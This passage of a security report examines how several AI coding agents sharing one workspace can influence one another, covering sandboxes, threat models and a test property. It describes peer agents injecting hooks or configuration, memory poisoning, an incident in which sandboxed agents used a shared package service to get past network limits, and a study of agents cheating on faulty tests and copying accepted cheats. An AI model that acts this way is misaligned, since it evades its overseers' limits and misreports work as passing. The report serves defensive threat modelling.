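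Agents may share more between worktrees than Git does. According to Anthropic's documentation of 24 November 2026, Claude Code's worktrees share project plugins. If a developer tells Claude Code in one worktree not to ask again about a command, that approval normally applies in all the repository's other worktrees too, and it remains after the first worktree is deleted.

Claude Code tries to keep a session inside its worktree by blocking edits to the main project folder and some commands that would run there. But these checks don't track every file a shell command writes, so the developer still needs Claude Code's permissions and sandbox. Like any check built into the tool that does the writing, they also don't restrict another vendor's agent.

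A separate clone, with its own Git data, avoids much of this sharing. In Docker's clone mode, the virtual machine can read the developer's repository but not change it, and the agent works on a private clone. The developer later downloads the agent's commits and chooses which ones to merge. The agent can still read the whole original folder, including untracked files that contain passwords, so Docker advises developers to store secrets elsewhere.

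Running several agents in one such virtual machine recreates the first design. Docker's *Use Git with sandboxes* notes that clone mode doesn't separate tasks inside a single sandbox, and suggests telling the agents to create their own branches or worktrees. This relies on each agent following the instruction, which wouldn't be necessary if each had its own sandbox and clone.

### What do cloud containers add?

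Vendors also run agents on their own computers. OpenAI runs Codex cloud tasks in isolated containers, in two phases. During setup, Codex can install packages over the network and use any secrets the developer has configured for the task. OpenAI then removes the secrets and starts the agent, which works offline unless the developer has turned on internet access.

Anthropic runs its cloud sessions in virtual machines that it manages. By default, the agent can reach only approved network addresses. A program outside the machine holds the developer's GitHub credential and gives the agent a more limited one for the repository.

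These designs keep the agent away from the developer's home folder, local database and other agents' settings. They work well for tasks that the developer can describe in advance and check afterwards. But Anthropic warns that an agent with any network access can leak what it can read, and isolation doesn't stop the agent from sending prompts and files to the model's provider. Once the developer downloads the changes and opens them locally, the developer's programs may also load configuration from them.

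OpenAI recommends reviewing Codex's changes like any other proposed change, with tests suited to the task. An organisation that hosts Claude Code's cloud sessions on its own machines becomes responsible for the isolation, network limits and Git credentials. Isolation layers can also have flaws. While testing Aegis OS on Linux, Zhao found that two groups of attacks had failed only because a mistake hid the workspace from the sandbox.

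### What still crosses between separate copies?

When each agent has its own copy of the project, the graph's arrows for project files pass through the merge. If the writer changes the reviewer's settings in the writer's copy, the reviewer doesn't load the change until someone merges it and updates the reviewer's copy.

The reviewer also has to examine the writer's code before anyone merges it. If the reviewer opens the writer's copy as its own project, it may also load the writer's configuration. It would be safer to start the reviewer in the approved version and give it the change set to read. Claude Code does something similar with subagents, the helpers it starts for part of a task. A subagent in its own worktree takes its starting instructions from the main conversation, even if the worktree's instruction files are different.

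The reviewer may also have to run the writer's code to test it, and should do so in a sandbox that has no access to the reviewer's credentials or the live database.

Harmful source code can still pass the merge check, which looks only for sensitive files. Zhao acknowledges that such code could do damage if someone later runs it outside Aegis OS without reviewing it.

Some connections, such as a shared test database, don't pass through project files. Aegis OS lets agents in the same organisation exchange messages without approval, which helps them coordinate but also lets one influence another. For supported agents, Docker's sandboxes share a store of skills with the developer's computer by default. The sandboxes also let an agent request signatures or logins with the developer's keys, although the agent can't read the keys.

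### What do separate copies cost?

Anthropic rates the setup effort as minimal for its built-in sandbox on macOS, medium for a development container and high for a virtual machine. A cloud session needs no setup, but it requires a subscription and, for a project on GitHub, a connected account.

Copying the source files can be very quick. Aegis OS copied a 1,000-file project of 78 megabytes in 6.3 milliseconds on a Mac, where creating a Git worktree took 125 milliseconds. Aegis OS is faster because its copies share disk space until an agent changes a file. Sharing also reduced the space needed for ten agents' copies, each with a few changed files, from 781 megabytes to 19.5.

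The time it takes to copy a workspace doesn't include all the setup an agent may need. Aegis OS leaves installed packages and build results out of the copy. A Claude Code worktree also starts without installed packages or files that Git ignores, so the developer may have to reinstall the packages. Claude Code can copy selected ignored files automatically, but if those files contain passwords, each new worktree gets the passwords too.

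Merge conflicts take more time. In *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026) tried to merge pairs of pull requests that had been open at the same time. Conflicts occurred in 19.8% of 601 pairs from the same vendor's agent and 41.7% of 115 pairs from different vendors' agents. These figures include only conflicts in the text, not combinations that merge cleanly and then fail to run.

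The difference between the two groups doesn't prove that mixing vendors causes conflicts. Different vendors' agents had overlapping pull requests in only 122 of the 2,807 projects, and those projects may have been busier or harder to divide. But 19.8% is already substantial. *AgenticFlict* (2026) compared agents' pull requests with the main version of each project and found that 27.67% conflicted.

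In about 42% of the conflicts that Xu and colleagues found, either one agent had deleted a file that the other had changed, or both had created different files with the same name. Source code made up 84.4% of the conflicting files, while configuration and automated builds made up only 4.0%. Developers will therefore spend most of their time resolving conflicts in ordinary code, and configuration has to be checked separately from conflicts.

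Agents can resolve some conflicts themselves. In *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, 2026), one agent divided a task among others, which worked in separate worktrees and tested their changes before merging. If a merge failed, the agent that made the change resolved the conflict. With the 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the average score on writing Python libraries rose from 53.1% for one agent to 59.1% for a team with four workers. But the team took more than twice as long and cost more than four times as much.

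Dividing work between agents can also make the results worse. *CooperBench* (2026) merged two agents' changes and ran the tests for both features on the combined code. *Claim Plane* (2026) summarises those results as a coordination penalty across more than 600 tasks. It proposes settling, before the agents start writing, which of them may edit what.

Developers already use simpler versions of that idea. Of the 14 participants in *ParallelPilot* (2026), 11 divided the code and tasks so agents wouldn't touch each other's work. One participant used only one branch at a time because several became confusing too quickly, while another accepted overlaps and resolved the conflicts later.

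Separate copies also interrupt live collaboration. With a shared folder, the developer can watch the writer's changes appear in the editor, correct a line and ask the writer to continue. With Docker's clone mode, those changes reach the developer's computer only after a download or upload. Docker recommends the shared folder when the developer and the agent take turns on a single branch, and clone mode when several agents work on one repository.

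### How do the four approaches compare?

A developer can combine these approaches, for example by giving each agent a separate copy and a narrow set of capabilities. They differ in how much someone has to list and in where agents can still influence each other:

| | Deny lists | Capabilities | One common boundary | Separate copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What must someone list?** | Forbidden paths and actions, in every agent's rules | The objects and actions that each agent may use | The folders, network addresses and credentials available inside | The contents of each copy, and the changes that need special treatment at the merge |
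| **What does a new tool change?** | Every other tool may need new entries | Someone must grant the tool access, and may need to protect its configuration from broad existing grants | The computer stays protected, but the tool and its peers can influence each other | The tool needs its own copy, and the merge check must recognise its configuration |
| **What still crosses?** | Forgotten files, and files that are both work and configuration | Anything that overlapping grants allow, including code that another program later runs | Everything the agents share inside, and project files that outside programs also use | Merged changes, shared services and credentials, and messages between agents |
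| **What is the burden on users?** | Little setup, but lists need upkeep and approvals interrupt work | Someone must choose suitable grants, and some development tools may fail | One environment to maintain, and a review before outside programs use the project | Extra installations, merge conflicts, reviews and less live collaboration |
| **How strong is the evidence?** | Wide use shows that they are practical, while public flaw records show repeated repairs | Working operating systems support the principle, but Commey's attack tests covered one small project | Containers and virtual machines are established technology, and vendors document what a shared project folder leaves open | Zhao's tests support the design but come from its developer, Terok has no measurements, and studies of real projects show the cost of conflicts |

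## What should a threat model for a shared environment include?

A threat model is a written account of what someone wants to protect, what could go wrong, and which parts of the system they have decided to trust. For one agent working alone, it mostly has to cover that agent's own limits, but in a shared environment it also has to cover everything each program accepts from the others.

### Treat every language model as untrusted

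*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, three American universities and elsewhere, recommends treating the model inside an agent the way an operating system treats an ordinary program. The model may request anything, but software outside the model decides what to allow. The same limits should stop a bad request whether the model followed a prompt injection, made a mistake or pursued an aim of its own.

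The parts that have to work correctly are the trusted computing base. In a coding agent, they include the operating system, the sandbox, the policy that states what the agent may do, and the reference monitor that checks each action against the policy. The paper lists five principles for such systems, and a second agent makes each of them harder to follow:

| Principle | What it requires | What a second agent changes |
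|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Each component has only the permissions its task needs | The developer must also count what an agent could do through its peers |
| Tamper resistance | Nothing untrusted can alter the trusted computing base | One agent's policy may be an ordinary project file to another |
| Complete mediation | The reference monitor checks every request | Each vendor's monitor checks only its own agent's requests |
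| Secure information flow | Secret data can't reach untrusted places, even in several steps | Data can leave through a peer that has network access |
| Human weak link | The design allows for people who misread prompts or misconfigure policies | The user answers prompts from several programs, each about its own action only |

The paper applies these principles to eleven real attacks on AI products. Its summary links all eleven to information flow, six to excess privilege and two to tampering with trusted components. The two tampering cases involved the memory where ChatGPT stores a user's preferences and Amp, a coding agent that could change its own settings. The paper's longer description of a Cursor case also mentions tampering, which would make three.

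For Amp, the paper recommends settings that the agent can't change without human approval. In a shared environment, that rule has to cover the other agents too, so a threat model should list everything one agent trusts that another is allowed to edit.

The paper also cautions against using a second model as the reference monitor. Nobody can specify a model's decisions exactly, so nobody can prove that it will apply a policy consistently. When Claude Code or Codex lets a model approve actions, the threat model should treat this as a way to reduce risk, not as a security boundary.

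A threat model should list shared services as well as shared files, because a service that several agents can write to may also connect them. In an incident that OpenAI described in 2026, agents in separately sandboxed runs used a shared package service to communicate and get past network limits, without an outside attacker directing them. The paper attributes this to limits that didn't cover the shared service and argues that the incident doesn't prove containment hopeless, though some security researchers doubt that any limits will hold against very capable agents.

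### Who acts?

The threat model should name every person and program that can change something another program relies on:

- Each agent. Assume that its model is fully steered and will attempt anything its program and sandbox permit.
- Each agent's extensions and tool servers. They run their own code, sometimes outside the agent's sandbox, and their results enter the model's context.
- The editor and its extensions. They can rewrite a settings file or run a project's tasks without any language model.
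- The user. Someone has to set the policy, so the threat model trusts the user's deliberate choices. It shouldn't assume that the user reads every prompt.
- Outside contributors. They have no account on the computer, but their bug reports, code and packages reach the agents.

Assuming that an agent is fully steered saves the developer from guessing how well each model resists injections, even if the assumption seems pessimistic for a model that resists most of them. The analysis also remains valid when a vendor replaces the model.

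The developer can work through the agents one at a time. But the writer and the reviewer might both read the same hostile bug report, so in a stricter version the developer also treats the two as a single attacker with both sets of powers and works out what that attacker could do to the editor.

### What needs protecting, and how does influence travel?

The shop's live data, the developer's credentials and the project's history need protection. The limits on each program also need protection, because an agent that loses them can endanger everything else.

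MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, includes several that are relevant to a shared environment: changing an agent's configuration, changing the memory it keeps between sessions, stealing credentials from its configuration, and controlling an agent that runs on the user's machine. MITRE warns that a changed configuration can outlast the agent that changed it and "affects any agents that share the configuration".

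The threat model should record how each shared thing affects its reader, because that determines which defence can work:

- The program that loads settings, hooks and tool-server definitions can refuse particular entries.
- Free text in instruction files and stored memory doesn't allow such precise checks, so it matters more who wrote it. Memory is the harder of the two to supervise, because it may be outside the project and its Git history.
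- Local services can carry text as well as data. If the writer adds a product description to the test database and the reviewer reads it, the text has passed between them without any change to a project file.
- Credentials transfer power directly. An agent that can read a peer's key may be able to use the service itself, and the peer's approval prompts and sandbox then make no difference.
- Source code, tests and build scripts run with the powers of whoever runs them.

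### When does a file take effect?

Some changes take effect within seconds, because the editor reloads a file or the reviewer runs a test. Many settings and instructions take effect when the next session starts. Hooks run when a particular event occurs, and a build definition may not run until someone uploads a branch. Changes to memory can take the longest to have an effect. OWASP (2025), a non-profit foundation that publishes security guidance, lists memory poisoning among its ten main risks for agentic applications and notes that such poisoning has changed agents' behaviour long after the original interaction.

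For each shared file, the threat model should record when a program loads it, whether anyone can review a change to the file first, and how long the effect lasts. It should also record approvals, since an agent may store a decision not to ask again.

This also affects recovery. Suppose the developer discovers on Wednesday that the writer followed an injected instruction on Monday. Closing the writer's session isn't enough, because the reviewer may have loaded the writer's changes on Tuesday and saved changes of its own. MITRE recommends recording the source of each memory update and keeping known good versions to restore. The same practice would work for configuration.

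### The property to test

A threat model is more useful if it leads to a test that can fail. For a shared environment, the main property is:

**No agent can raise a peer's authority, during its session or afterwards.**

To make this precise, let P(B, t) be the set of actions that agent B could take at time t without new consent from the user. For every agent A, every peer B and every time t after A starts:

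**P(B, t) if A does its worst ⊆ P(B, t) if A does nothing**

The symbol ⊆ means that every action in the set on the left is also in the set on the right. The developer can still give B new powers, because those appear on both sides. A might also break B's settings so that B can do less, which could be a serious nuisance but wouldn't violate this property.

A vendor or company can test the property in a disposable copy of the environment. A script replaces A's model and, within A's normal limits, tries to make a harmless change to each kind of configuration that B loads. The tester then compares B's permissions, hooks and tool servers with a list made before the test. B fails if it has gained anything without asking the user. Two agents and an editor make six ordered pairs, and each pair needs two checks, one while A's session is open and one after B restarts, for twelve checks in all.

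A passed test covers only the versions and routes the tester tried, but it is still worth having because other assurances depend on it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that if someone narrows an explicit policy, everything it already forbade stays forbidden. This holds only while the policy and its enforcement stay intact, so a peer that can edit the policy removes that guarantee.

The property doesn't prevent A from influencing how B uses the powers it already has. If the reviewer may delete records from the test database, a misleading instruction could lead it to delete the wrong ones. Some of this influence is unavoidable when agents work on the same code, as the graph of agents and arrows showed. The threat model therefore needs a second list, showing the worst each program could do with its present powers. The developer can then reduce those powers until the worst item on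 the list is tolerable.

### What does published guidance cover?

OWASP, MITRE and NIST publish guidance that helps with parts of this threat model, but much of their writing on groups of agents is about agents meant to cooperate. OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) describes its subject as autonomous agents "coordinating to achieve shared or distributed goals", and NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes "multiple agents working in concert". These descriptions fit a team of agents designed by one company, but the writer and the reviewer may never exchange a message, and each vendor may be unaware that the other's agent is there.

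OWASP's list of ten risks for agentic applications includes insecure communication between agents and failures that cascade through automated systems. A developer could apply both to a shared folder by treating each file that passes between agents as a message. But a settings file may lack the sender and intended recipient that a message normally has.

MITRE comes closest to the problem, with its warning about agents that share a configuration. The catalogue has also grown quickly. MITRE (2026) reported in May that its Secure AI project had helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, along with more than ten mitigations. The July version of ATLAS describes 37 mitigations in total. None is specifically about protecting one agent's configuration from a peer, but three can help:

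- Segmentation puts boundaries around agents' tools and data, for example with containers.
- Memory hardening limits who may change an agent's memory and keeps a history of changes.
- Permissions for shared tools should follow the agent that calls them, so a tool server with broad access doesn't lend that access to every agent. This resembles the reduced permissions that Felt and colleagues proposed for phone apps.

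MITRE also maintains D3FEND, a catalogue of defences. Its page on *Modify AI Agent Configuration* defines the technique but doesn't yet link it to any of the files or systems in the catalogue.

NIST has the least finished guidance of the three. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* project aims to adapt its standard catalogue of security controls to AI, which US agencies now call "Super Intelligence" under a September 2026 executive order. NIST plans separate guidance for single agents and for multi-agent systems, but as of 20 October 2026 the only draft available was an outline for predictive AI, which forecasts outcomes from past data. The multi-agent guidance could still cover tools that merely share a workspace if NIST widened the guidance's description.

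### What if nobody is attacking?

Agents can also influence each other without an attacker or any change to their settings. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and a total of 20,111 agents.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test was wrong, so a correct solution would fail it. The instructions told agents not to bypass the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it broke these rules to pass the faulty test. In the team experiments, agents could also open a shared record of their teammates' earlier code, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted it.

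| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, with only honest work in the record | 4% |
| In a team, with an accepted cheat in the record | 94% |
| After an AI reviewer had judged a teammate's cheat, almost always rejecting it | 34% |
| In a network of 256 agents, with no cheating neighbour | 2% |
| In the same networks, with at least one cheating neighbour | 44% |

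In new teams with an empty record, 33% of agents cheated in the first round without an example to follow. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling the agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When agents working alone received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

A developer who uses one agent to check another could overestimate how much protection the second agent adds. Suppose a writing agent and a reviewing agent each break a certain rule in 7% of tasks when working alone. If their violations were independent, both would break the rule in about 0.5% of tasks (0.07 × 0.07). If the reviewer instead copied the writer's violation 94% of the time, both would break it in about 6.6% of tasks, which is 13 times as often. The figures come from different experiments, so this calculation is only an illustration.

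The size of the effect depends heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Every OpenAI model in the study and two smaller open models were more likely to cheat after seeing an accepted cheat. A developer who mixes vendors might therefore get a more independent reviewer or one that copies more readily. Most of the experiments used a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. All the tasks were of one kind.

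The influence also faded when the context changed. On a new problem within the same conversation, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. Starting the reviewer in a new session should therefore help, although it will still be able to read the writer's code.

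The timing of warnings also mattered. When the record had no labels, a warning from an honest agent in the team's chat reduced the number of cheaters from 54 to 18 out of 84. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. In the web shop, before anyone marks the discount code as finished, the reviewer could run tests that the writer can't read or change.

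No agent in these experiments needed new permissions to cheat, so a test that checks only permissions would not detect the cheating. The threat model should list shared test results, reviews and records of accepted work as separate channels.

### Who should fix a fault between two products?

Suppose the writer adds a hook to the reviewer's project settings, and the reviewer's program runs it the next morning. The writer's vendor could reply that the developer allowed its agent to edit the project, and the reviewer's vendor that the developer chose to trust the project. Both would be right about their own products, and the fault could go unfixed.

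For security exercises, MITRE recommends assigning each finding to a responsible owner, tracking the repair and testing again. That still leaves the question of which vendor should be the owner. A reasonable division would be:

| What went wrong | Who should repair it first |
|---|---|
| A program gained powers from a file that a peer could write | The vendor of the program that loaded the file |
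| An agent wrote somewhere its documented limits should have blocked | That agent's vendor |
| A shared service carried out an agent's request with powers the agent shouldn't have | Whoever runs or configured the service |
| Every product followed its documentation, but the combination was too powerful | The developer or administrator, with clearer warnings from the vendors |

The vendor of the program that loads a file is usually best placed to fix the first kind of fault, because a check made when the file is loaded works no matter which program wrote the file.

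That vendor might object that a competitor's agent made the harmful change. The objection is fair if the agent broke its own documented limits. But if the change was an ordinary edit in a folder the agent was allowed to work in, fixing that agent would leave the same route open to every other program. The competitor can still help by adding a temporary rule while the first vendor prepares a lasting fix.

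A vendor's disclosure scope states which faults it will accept as security reports. It should explicitly cover faults that arise when one program loads a file another program wrote. If the scope excluded everything inside a trusted project, no vendor would be responsible for many of these faults. Researchers who find one should privately send the same report to both vendors, naming both products and their versions and identifying which program wrote the file and which loaded it.

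### The web shop's threat model

In the web shop, the writer may edit the project and run tests. The reviewer may do the same and also query the test database. The editor formats code, runs the project's tasks and has all the rights of the developer's account. The developer could use this checklist:

| What they share | Who could change or use it | When it takes effect | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
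| Settings, hooks and tool servers | Any program that can write where they are stored | At start-up, on reload or at a set event | Can a program gain powers only from places its peers can't write to, or with the developer's consent? |
| Instruction files | Both agents, the editor and outside contributors | Usually when a session starts | Has a person read every line that changed since the last approved version? |
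| Stored memory | The agent that keeps it, and any program that can reach the store | In any later session | Can the developer read, delete and restore entries, and are peers kept out? |
| Code, tests and build scripts | Both agents, the editor and outside contributors | When someone runs them | Do they run without live data or credentials they don't need? |
| Git's settings and hooks | Any program that can write to the repository's data | At a later Git command | Are they still the ones the developer chose? |
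| Test database and local copy of the shop | All three programs | At the next request | Do they hold only test data, and does each agent have its own limited login? |
| Credentials | Any program that can read them | Immediately | Does each agent have its own narrow key, which the developer can cancel separately? |
| Test results and reviews | Both agents | When the other agent relies on them | Can the reviewer run tests that the writer couldn't see or change? |

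The developer should start with the writer's influence on the reviewer, because the reviewer has access that the writer lacks. The reviewer fails the test if the writer can add a tool server to the reviewer's settings without the developer's consent. If the writer can only change code that the reviewer runs in a tight sandbox, the reviewer passes, and the developer puts the remaining risk on the second list.

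The editor could pass the test and still be the most dangerous of the three programs, because it already has all the rights of the developer's account and the agents can hardly raise its authority. If the editor started a task that a sandboxed agent wrote, the task would run with the developer's full rights. The developer should therefore review changes to the project's tasks before the editor loads them, or run the editor's tasks in a sandbox too.

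MITRE advises repeating security exercises when a system's components, use or surroundings change. In the web shop, such changes would include installing an editor extension, adding a tool server or giving an agent a new key.
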